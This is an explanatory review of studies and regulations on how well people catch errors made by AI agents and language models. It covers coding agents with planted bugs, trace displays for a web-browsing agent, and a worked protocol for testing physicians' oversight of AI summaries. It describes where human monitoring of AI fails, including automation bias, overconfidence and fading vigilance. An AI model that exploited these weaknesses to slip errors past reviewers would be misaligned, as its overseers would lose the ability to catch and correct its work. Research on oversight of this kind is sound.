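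Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The choice of bug mattered even more. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing error, but only one of 12 fixed a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes because the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The overall 39% is therefore an average over six particular bugs, and a different six could easily have given a very different figure.

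### Can anyone see good checking from the outside?

A company can't plant bugs in everything to test whether its developers are checking properly, so a visible sign of careful checking would be useful. Time spent on a task seems to be an unreliable sign. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. They also spent longer on the class-merging task, which nearly everyone got wrong, than on the billing task (8.7 minutes, compared with 6.1), so requiring every review to last at least eight minutes would not have helped them find the class-merging bug.

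When people fixed the defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they didn't fix it. Careful reading can therefore look like inactivity in a log.

Eye movements, recorded with smart glasses, didn't reliably indicate how well people checked. People moved their eyes less often on tasks where they fixed the defect. But among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the differences disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's two tasks. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't separate good checking from bad either. Participants also filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each task, but the paper's main text doesn't report the results.

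People's ratings of their thoroughness were somewhat more informative than their confidence. The same 16 people rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the task they got right. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful, since people use the scale differently. Participants also rated themselves after the task, so finding a bug may have made them feel thorough.

One of the more hopeful results comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They did extra checks about as often as before but recognized the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%, which suggests that their checks got better. The improvement is hard to interpret, however, because the paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate (how often people rejected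 or spoiled the correct code). One participant said that seeing the results of the earlier solutions made him or her suspect a trap, and people who expect a trap may also find faults in correct code.

### After a visible failure

Several interviewees said that an obvious failure made them start paying attention again. The experiment hints that this attention fades quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

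If this is right, it's a problem for overseeing reliable agents, because an agent that gets 19 tasks in 20 right will usually make its mistakes just after a success, when people are paying the least attention.

But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the difference is barely significant (p = 0.046). Only two of the six functions appeared in both groups' tasks, so one group may have had harder bugs. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for difficulty, but they call the result suggestive.

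The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The paper reports that people fixed 40% of the silent defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the successes in the two groups (12 and 1) total 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's result would be 2 of 11. People fixed almost the same share (39%) of the silent defects that came *before* the visible failure, so the failures brought no overall improvement.

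### Checking an agent that browses the web

Overseers can run tests on an agent's code, but when an agent has searched the web for an answer, they may have only its trace to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that can use a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

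In the first study, people used the agent with its ordinary trace of written steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Half of those participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

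Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays for the second study:

- The **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The **citation** display gave a short written account of the answer and how the agent had reached it, with links to screenshots.
- The **specification** listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a check mark next to those the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

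People judged three outputs with each display, two of them wrong. They could always open the full trace as well.

| Display | Judged wrong outputs correctly | Judged right outputs correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

With the usual correction for perfect scores, these figures give a d′ of about 0.9 for the flowchart, 0.9 for the citation display and 2.1 for the specification. The specification seems to have helped people distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones, while the citation display mainly made them more willing to object. But each row rests on only 35 judgments, and each display came with different tasks, so the errors in the specification tasks may just have been easier to spot.

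People who accepted a wrong answer often gave as their reason that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because "look up the ticket price" is a sensible step even if the agent then copies the wrong price. But people also felt lost without the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display.

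On average, participants liked the full trace least of the four options but ranked it best for checking an answer.

### Faster, surer and no better at finding errors

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Readers could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four outputs with this display and four with the standard trace. Half the outputs were wrong.

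| | Standard display | New display | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per output | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed one, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

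The new display cut the time to find an error by 41 seconds, although the interval includes zero. Accuracy with the new display was 77.1%, only two more correct judgments out of 48 than with the standard one. The averages in the paper imply that both came from fewer false alarms, since people found 13 of the 24 errors with each display.

They also became more confident about the errors they missed. With the standard display, people who accepted an output gave an average confidence of 5.05 when it was right and 3.64 when it was wrong, so a colleague could have looked for errors by rechecking the outputs accepted with the least confidence. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so confidence no longer helped identify errors. Each display had only 11 missed errors, though, so the true change could be much smaller.

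The researchers suspect that the check marks are responsible. They made the displays by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check mark even if the trace wrongly recorded it as met. In a working product, a model would have to fill in the list and could add its own mistakes. Model overseers, by contrast, became more suspicious when they saw detailed lists of checks, so they would have been a misleading substitute for people here.

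The study may also understate how much a good display can help. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life, so a display that points to the doubtful parts might make more difference there.

### Alerts on a submarine

Operators are less free than these participants to stop and redo the work. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a submarine technician who monitors a network of nearly a thousand devices for cyberattacks while also running the combat system. An AI system investigates suspicious events and writes out its reasoning, which the technician must review. Real intrusions appear in the same list as notices about outdated printer software, so the technician learns to ignore the list.

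The paper proposes adjusting the number of reviews to the technician's workload. The system would estimate workload from the submarine's data, without sensors on the technician's body. For example, more than 15 nearby vessels, or three maneuvers within an hour, would count as a high workload. The AI system would then handle more minor alerts itself and show the technician only the riskiest steps in its reasoning.

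This is a design, with no participants and no measurement of error detection. Nobody has yet tested whether these signals predict how well a technician reviews alerts, and Conklin and colleagues call their main claim "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". They also note that a technician who sees fewer alerts may start approving them without thinking. They would therefore log every alert the system handled alone and have technicians periodically review some of them.

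For future tests, they suggest measuring both the miss rate and the number of catches per unit of the operator's capacity. Using only the second measure would be a mistake. Suppose 8 of 100 alerts are real intrusions. A technician who reviews 10 alerts and catches 4 intrusions has 0.4 catches per review, while one who reviews 50 and catches 7 has 0.14. The first technician has almost three times as many catches per review but misses four intrusions, while the second misses one.

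### A chatbot or a dashboard for factory managers

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, did run an experiment, with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. About half questioned a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the rest used a dashboard of charts and tables. Both had the same data from a simulated factory. Everyone did three tasks, from the easiest to the hardest:

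| Task | Accuracy: chatbot | Accuracy: dashboard | Time: chatbot | Time: dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Overall accuracy was 75.6% with the chatbot and 73.0% with the dashboard, a difference that could easily be chance. Managers with the chatbot reported a lower workload on raw NASA-TLX, but the gap shrank by more than half between the easiest task and the hardest. Figliè and colleagues write in their discussion that this advantage disappeared. Their own estimates show that it was still there on the hardest task, where the chatbot's users felt less strain but were no more accurate and no faster. (Since the order never changed, practice or tiredness could explain some of the change between tasks.)

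The study measured the quality of decisions but not whether the chatbot's users noticed mistakes in its answers, so it can't show whether they had less searching to do or had stopped checking. It assessed reliance by asking managers whether they would act on the information alone, not by observing what they did, and the two groups gave similar answers.

### Drones in a rescue

The largest reported drop in workload comes from *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Ten drone operators directed three drones in a simulated search for survivors. They either wrote the control code by hand or told a language model what they wanted, and the model wrote a plan and the code to carry it out. In one version the drones followed the first plan immediately, and in another the operator had to approve the plan and could ask for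 changes. Each operator tried every method in ten scenarios, for a total of 100 missions per method.

| | Code written by hand | Model, no review | Model, operator reviews the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful missions | 87% | 62% | 94% |
| Average time | 21.6 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| NASA-TLX | 71.2 | 42.8 | 28.3 |

The fall from 71.2 to 28.3 is 42.9 points, or about 60%, not 42.9% as the paper describes it. The comparison also somewhat favors the model, since almost anyone would find writing and debugging Python for 20 minutes tiring.

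It is unclear whether reviewing the plan made the work easier or harder. In the paper's table, operators who reviewed the plan had the lower workload, as above, but according to its text, review *raised* the score from 28.3 to 42.8. The text's version seems more plausible, because reviewing a plan takes some effort. If it is correct, the workload with review was 28.4 points, or 40%, lower than when writing code by hand.

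In Ji and colleagues' study, 94% of missions succeeded with operators' input, compared with 62% without it. This is good indirect evidence that the input helped, but the study didn't directly measure how well operators detected errors. They report that the model successfully made a new plan in 97% of the cases operators flagged, but not what share of the faulty plans operators flagged or how many sound plans they sent back.

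Half of the failures without review (19 of 38) happened when drones flew into dangerous winds that appeared after the mission began. In the paper's example of useful feedback, an operator receives a weather alert and tells the system to avoid the northwest. This gives the model information it didn't have, which is valuable but different from noticing a mistake in its plan. To separate the two, the researchers could have recorded which plans were already faulty when operators first saw them, and which of those operators approved.

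## How should a study of oversight usefulness be designed?

Researchers can find out which faulty outputs people approved only if they plan for it before the first participant arrives. Suppose a hospital has a language model that turns each patient's record into a one-page summary, and it wants to know whether these summaries help physicians decide on treatment. Forty physicians are willing to take part. The protocol below is one reasonable way to answer the question. (All of its results are invented.)

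### Choosing the comparison

The physicians read written cases and write a treatment plan for each. They work in three conditions: with the full record alone, with the record and the current summary, and with the record and a changed summary in which every statement links to the note it came from. Each pair of conditions answers a different question:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
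| Current summary and record alone | Is the tool the hospital already has worth using? |
| Changed summary and current summary | Is the new design better than the old one? |
| Changed summary and record alone | If the hospital adopts the new design, will physicians do better than with no summary? |

Developers often compare only the changed summary with the current one, which can mislead. If physicians chose an acceptable treatment in 75% of cases with the patient record alone, 70% with the current summary and 73% with the changed one, the developer could truthfully report a 3-point improvement even though physicians still did worse with the summary than without it.

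Physicians in every condition should keep their usual search engines and reference works, unlike in the Madrid trial of a diagnostic copilot. A hospital that can run only two conditions should compare the current summary with the record alone, since there is little point in improving the summary if nobody needs it.

### Answering once or twice

The two-step protocol suits advice such as a suggested diagnosis but is a poor fit for summaries. A summary is supposed to save the physician from reading the whole record. If she has to read the record and write a plan before she sees the summary, the study removes the benefit it was meant to measure. It also removes most of the danger, because she will already know about the swollen calf. In the main study, she should therefore answer once, with the summary available from the start, as on the ward.

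Two-step answers can still show how often a summary leads someone to abandon a correct plan. The researchers could collect them from a separate group of perhaps a dozen physicians and keep the results out of the main comparison.

### Crossover or parallel groups?

Each physician works in one condition in a parallel-group study and in every condition in a crossover study. A crossover study compares each physician with herself, so it needs far fewer people. With only 40 physicians, the hospital should choose a crossover.

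The weakness of a crossover is that one session can affect the next. A physician who sees the same patient twice may remember the answer, so the researchers prepare three sets of 20 cases. Each physician sees every set once, in a different condition each time. The researchers randomize the order of the conditions and which set goes with which condition. They also leave a gap between sessions, called a washout. Four weeks should be long enough for most physicians to forget the details of 20 patients, though that figure is based on judgment rather than an established rule.

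A washout does less to reduce suspicion. A physician who notices in January that a summary left out an allergy will probably still be wary in February. Randomizing the order spreads this wariness across the conditions but doesn't remove it. As a check, the researchers can analyze only each physician's first session, which amounts to a small parallel-group trial. With 13 or 14 physicians per condition, the estimate will be imprecise, but a result in the opposite direction from the full analysis would be a warning.

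The participants should include junior and senior physicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support, although the studies did not all agree. If most participants are junior, the summaries may look more useful than they would be to the whole staff.

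Participants should also get about the same training as the people who will do the job. If the hospital plans to send its staff a two-page leaflet, an hour-long workshop on spotting errors would spoil the study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, advised in the 2016 edition of its human-factors guidance that test participants get about the same training as actual users, and that some time pass between training and testing, because people forget.

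### Planting the errors

The researchers should first find out what real mistakes look like. For example, they could have physicians check 300 of the model's past summaries against the patient records. Suppose 30 of them (10%) contain an error that could change the treatment. The errors in these 30 are the best templates for planted errors, because an invented error may be easier or harder to spot than one the model makes.

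| Kind of error | The record | The summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Swollen calf, knee surgery two weeks ago | Mentions neither |
| Reversal | Allergic to penicillin | No allergies |
| Out-of-date fact | Stopped taking blood thinners last month | Takes blood thinners |
| Missed trend | Kidney function has halved since March | Kidney function is normal |
| Wrong detail | Cough for three days | Cough for five days |

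Before anyone takes part in the study, a panel of experienced physicians rates how much harm each error could do. The first two errors in the table could kill the patient, while the last hardly matters. Most of the planted errors should affect which treatment is right, even if such errors are rare in practice. The FDA guidance similarly gives weight to rare situations in which a mistake could cause serious harm.

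Each of the 60 cases gets a sound summary and a faulty one. In each session with summaries, a physician sees 16 sound summaries and 4 faulty ones, chosen at random. The current and changed versions of a faulty summary contain the same error, so that neither design has easier errors. The researchers have to check the "sound" summaries thoroughly, because a physician who catches a real mistake in one will count as having raised a false alarm.

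Four faulty summaries in 20 is twice the real rate of 10%. To include four at the real rate, each session would need 40 cases, or 200 if only 2% of summaries were faulty. A higher share of faulty summaries saves time but makes people watchful, since someone who finds two errors in her first five summaries will look hard for a third. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this effect in 2005 by asking people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did.

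Physicians will probably catch a smaller share of errors on the ward than in the study, even though the errors are just as visible. The first planted error each physician encounters is the best guide to how she would perform on the ward, because she has not yet caught any others. But with only 40 first errors, the hit rate would have a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points, so it can only serve as a rough check.

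Before the study, the researchers tell the physicians what the hospital would tell them on the ward, perhaps that a model wrote the summaries and that it can make mistakes. They don't say how many errors to expect. The hospital's ethics committee must approve this, and the physicians should know that they will learn the study's full purpose at the end.

The debriefing has to wait until after the last session, or it would alert people to the errors still to come. The interviewer starts with neutral questions, such as whether anything was confusing, and then turns to particular errors. The FDA guidance suggests asking "What happened? How did that happen?" about every error and accepting the answers without judgment. It also warns that someone who made several errors may have no complaints and may not have noticed any of them.

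The researchers then show each physician every error she encountered, including those she missed, so that nobody leaves believing a false fact. They ask her not to describe the errors to colleagues who still have sessions left. They should also promise in advance that her manager will never see her score, since a physician who fears for her job will check more carefully than she normally does.

### Choosing what to measure

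A study with ten main outcomes will probably find an improvement in one of them by chance, so the researchers choose one before they start. Here it is the share of treatment plans that the panel finds acceptable. Because the study contains more faulty summaries than the ward does, they adjust the result:

adjusted result = (1 − real error rate) × result with sound summaries + real error rate × result with faulty summaries

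| | Record alone | Current summary | Changed summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable plans, sound summaries | – | 82% | 82% |
| Acceptable plans, faulty summaries | – | 55% | 65% |
| Adjusted to a 10% error rate | 75% | 79.3% | 80.3% |

With the current summary, the adjusted result is 0.90 × 82 + 0.10 × 55 = 79.3%, about 4 points better than with the record alone. If a third of the real summaries were faulty, the result would be 73%, and physicians would do better without the summaries. These figures may still be slightly too high, because physicians on the ward will be less watchful than those in the study.

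The panel uses the full record to list acceptable plans for each case. Two scorers then mark the physicians' plans without knowing which condition each plan came from. Physicians enter their plans in a form with separate boxes for tests, drugs and follow-up, so that phrases copied from a summary don't reveal the condition.

A few other measures cover understanding, effort and reliance:

| Goal | Measure | When |
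|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Three questions written from the record, on the facts, what they mean and what may happen next | After the plan, in 4 randomly chosen cases per session |
| Effort | Minutes per case, and the six NASA-TLX ratings reported separately | Each case, and the end of each session |
| Reliance | Hits and false alarms, with d′ and c calculated from them | Every case with a summary |
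| Confidence | Her percentage estimate that the panel will accept her plan | Every case |

A physician scores a hit if she corrects the planted error or writes a plan that takes the true fact into account. The researchers should separately record what the FDA calls "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake but corrects it before it does harm. If a physician prescribes penicillin and then deletes it after opening the allergy list, the final plan alone would not show that she had prescribed it.

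The FDA guidance advises against timing tasks in this kind of safety test unless speed matters clinically. That makes sense when the only question is whether people can use a device safely. But the hospital is considering the summaries partly to save time, so it has to measure time and report it next to the errors.

### Setting a limit on harm

The hospital also has to decide in advance how much harm would rule the summaries out. Otherwise, people who like the tool will find reasons to accept whatever harm the study shows.

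Suppose the panel marks some plans as dangerous, such as sending home a patient who has a clot. The hospital could decide to use the summaries only if the study shows that they raise the share of dangerous plans by less than 3 percentage points. This requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase to lie below 3 points.

The study must be able to test this limit. With 800 plans in each condition, about 5% of them dangerous, the difference between two conditions has a margin of error of roughly ±2 percentage points, so a harmless tool would usually fail if the hospital set the limit at 1 point. A limit of 3 points in the study should correspond to a smaller increase on the ward, because the study contains twice as many faulty summaries.

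### How many physicians?

In each condition with summaries, 40 physicians meet 4 planted errors each, which gives 160 chances to catch an error. These are not 160 independent pieces of evidence, because a careful physician tends to catch several errors and a hurried one tends to miss several. A *within-physician correlation* measures this tendency. A value of 0 means that one result tells nothing about the same person's other results, and 1 means that she catches either everything or nothing. The number of trials then shrinks like this:

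effective trials = all trials ÷ (1 + (errors per physician − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.1:

160 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.1) = 160 ÷ 1.3 = 123

If the physicians catch 60% of the errors, the margin is:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 123) = 0.087, or about ±9 points

| Design | Effective trials | Margin at a 60% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 physicians, 4 errors each | 123 | ±8.7 points |
| 40 physicians, 8 errors each | 188 | ±7.0 points |
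| 80 physicians, 4 errors each | 246 | ±6.1 points |

The last two designs both have 320 trials, but doubling the number of physicians helps more than doubling the number of errors each one sees. Adding physicians also avoids making each one more watchful by showing them more errors.

Comparing two designs takes more people than measuring one. Suppose the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 70%. With parallel groups, it would need about 230 physicians, 115 in each group. A crossover would need about 80, if a physician's results are as strongly correlated between sessions as within them. With 40 physicians, the hospital would probably miss any difference in hit rate smaller than about 15 percentage points.

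The study can measure the main outcome more precisely because all 20 cases in a session count towards it. On the same assumptions, the difference between the current summary and the record alone has a margin of about ±4 points. The hospital should therefore state in its protocol that it expects a fairly clear answer on whether summaries improve treatment plans, but only a rough one on which design helps physicians catch more errors.

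### Why four errors are not enough

This ignores differences between the errors. Suppose the researchers had saved effort by writing only four errors and showing them to every physician. Physicians might catch 90% of the penicillin errors, 70% of the outdated prescriptions, 55% of the missed trends and 25% of the missing calves. The average is 60%, and with 160 trials it looks fairly precise.

But the hospital wants to know about the thousands of errors the model will make next year, and it has tested only four. If they are a random sample of those errors, the average for all errors could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 100% (60 ± 44 points, using the usual formula for a sample of four). Recruiting 400 physicians would hardly narrow this range, because they would all see the same four errors. The result of the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also depended heavily on which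 bugs people got.

That is why the study uses 60 errors, although each physician sees only four in a session. If the 60 vary as much as the four above, the same 160 trials give a margin of about ±10 points for errors in general. Writing 60 errors takes longer but costs much less than recruiting hundreds of physicians.

The analysis has to reflect this design. A *mixed model* treats both the physicians and the cases as samples from larger groups:

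log-odds of a hit = average + effect of the display + effect of the physician + effect of the case

The odds are the chance of a hit divided by the chance of a miss, and modeling their logarithm keeps the predicted chance between 0% and 100%. The model estimates how much physicians differ from each other and how much cases differ. If the changed summary helped with only three of the 60 errors, an analysis that treated the cases as fixed might still show a clear benefit. A mixed model that lets the effect vary between cases would give a much more uncertain estimate.

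The psychologist Herbert Clark described the same mistake in 1973. Researchers had tested people on a few dozen words and drawn conclusions about language in general, although their statistics accounted only for differences between people.

### From written cases to real patients

Written cases are safe, but their records are complete and tidy. On a ward, a nurse's note may arrive an hour late or contradict the physician's. The next stage is therefore *silent running*, in which the model summarizes the records of real patients during their hospital stay, but nobody treating them sees the summaries. Reviewers compare a random sample of the summaries with the records and with what the physicians found on their own.

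Silent running shows how often the summaries are wrong under real conditions. If the error rate turned out to be 30% instead of 10%, the adjusted result for the current summary would fall from 79.3% to 73.9%, and the hospital should stop there. Even if reviewers find no dangerous errors in 300 summaries, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, or 10 in every 1,000 patients.

Silent running can't show how physicians respond to the summaries, so the last stage is live use. Wards can start in random order, as in the stepped-wedge trial of AI scribes in Wisconsin. The hospital decides beforehand what would make it pause live use, such as a serious injury that independent reviewers trace to a summary.

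A study also has to measure how reviewers' checking habits change over time. A physician who opens the source notes for every patient in the first week may open them for one in ten by the sixth month. Jerry and colleagues suggest that supervisors track how often automatic checks flag an output for review and how often reviewers override the same kind of output. They have not yet studied how these rates change over time, and a change can be hard to interpret.

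Suppose the physicians correct 60 of every 1,000 summaries in the first month and 35 in the sixth. The model may have improved, or the physicians may have stopped looking:

| Per 1,000 summaries | Faulty | Corrected | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Sixth month, if the model has improved | 58 | 35 | 60% |
| Sixth month, if people check less | 100 | 35 | 35% |

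An audit can separate the two. Each month, independent reviewers check 200 random summaries against the records and count how many of the errors they find had already been corrected by physicians. At an error rate of 10%, they would find about 20 errors a month. That is too few to judge by, but three months' worth would show a fall in the share corrected from 60% to 35%. The hospital could add a short session of simulated cases every six months, with new planted errors. It should also repeat part of the study whenever the developer replaces the model, because physicians may have learned to look for mistakes that the new model does not make.

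### Reporting the study

Medical journals use checklists of what a study has to report. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies of AI decision support with real patients. It includes how far users agreed with the system and why they departed from its advice. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomized trials and includes which version of the system was tested, what skills its users needed, how its output contributed to decisions, and what the researchers learned from its errors.

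Both checklists are older than ChatGPT. TRIPOD-LLM and CHART, published in 2025, deal with language models directly, including details such as the prompts. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop or evaluate language models in healthcare, and CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice.

The hospital could use DECIDE-AI to report the silent and live stages and CONSORT-AI to report the randomized comparison, adding the details about prompts and model versions that TRIPOD-LLM asks for. These checklists cover what to report, not what to measure, so a trial could follow CONSORT-AI fully without counting the errors that physicians missed.

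The hospital should therefore also publish the text of every planted error, the share of faulty summaries, what the researchers told the physicians, and the number of hits and false alarms for each case. Other researchers could then check whether the result depends on a few easy errors.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers, as appropriate, to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it isn't working properly, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*).

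These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some uses in education, hiring and credit scoring. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

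A summary tool falls under the medical-device part only if it counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment, so Article 14 may not apply to some tools. The rules for devices may also change again. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, the Commission proposed in December 2025 making the device regulations the main framework for medical AI. One way to do this would be to move medical devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in that section, and Article 14 isn't one of them.

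Article 14 doesn't specify any test with users. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A developer might satisfy a checklist by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, but that wouldn't show that any physician had caught an error.

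*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce. It also argues that by focusing on developers, the Act neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. This criticism seems fair, since a developer can write a warning but can't control how many patients a hospital has a physician see in a night. Awareness also has limits, since planted errors misled even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

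### What American rules and international standards require

In the United States, much depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January, software for clinicians isn't a device if it meets four criteria: it doesn't analyze images or signals, it works with medical information, it supports a clinician's judgment without replacing it, and it is intended to let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations. The guidance's examples include summaries of patient data.

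The last criterion describes the kind of oversight the hospital wants to test. The FDA recommends that software present the most important information first, avoid overloading the reader, and point out missing data. But on evidence, it says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. So a developer can often rely on a description of how a physician could check the output, without showing that physicians do.

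The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive tasks to meet the last criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. A summary tool might therefore be exempt from device regulation in an outpatient clinic but not in an emergency department, where the physician has minutes to decide about a breathless patient.

If the software is a device, the FDA's human-factors guidance applies. It is also non-binding but much stricter about evidence. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA revised the guidance in August without fundamentally changing what it expects from tests with users. Researchers should watch what people do instead of relying on their opinions, and should test on simulated cases before real ones. A company that finds serious errors and proposes more training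 as the fix has to show that the training works.

However, companies don't always have to report such tests to the FDA. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a public FDA briefing, describes three categories of submission that have applied since 1 August. Only the third requires a report on tests with users. It covers devices with *critical tasks*, in which a mistake could cause serious harm, unless the company can justify leaving the tests out, for example because the device is simple and familiar.

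One of the examples is software that detects growths in the digestive tract. If the company improves the detection algorithm but leaves the screen unchanged, the change falls into the first category, and the company has to send only a conclusion and a short summary. This is reasonable if the question is whether people can still operate the software. But a new algorithm makes different mistakes, and physicians who learned to catch the old ones may miss them.

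IEC 62366-1, the international standard on the usability of medical devices, also calls for evidence about users. The manufacturer identifies situations where a user's mistake could cause harm, improves the design through small tests, and then evaluates the finished interface. The standard sets no minimum share of a model's errors that users must catch.

Under both the FDA guidance and IEC 62366-1, what a test shows therefore depends heavily on which tasks the manufacturer lists. A test of "read the summary" may show only that physicians can find and open it, while a test of "notice when the summary leaves out something that changes the treatment" requires faulty summaries. A hospital buying such a tool can ask to see the list.
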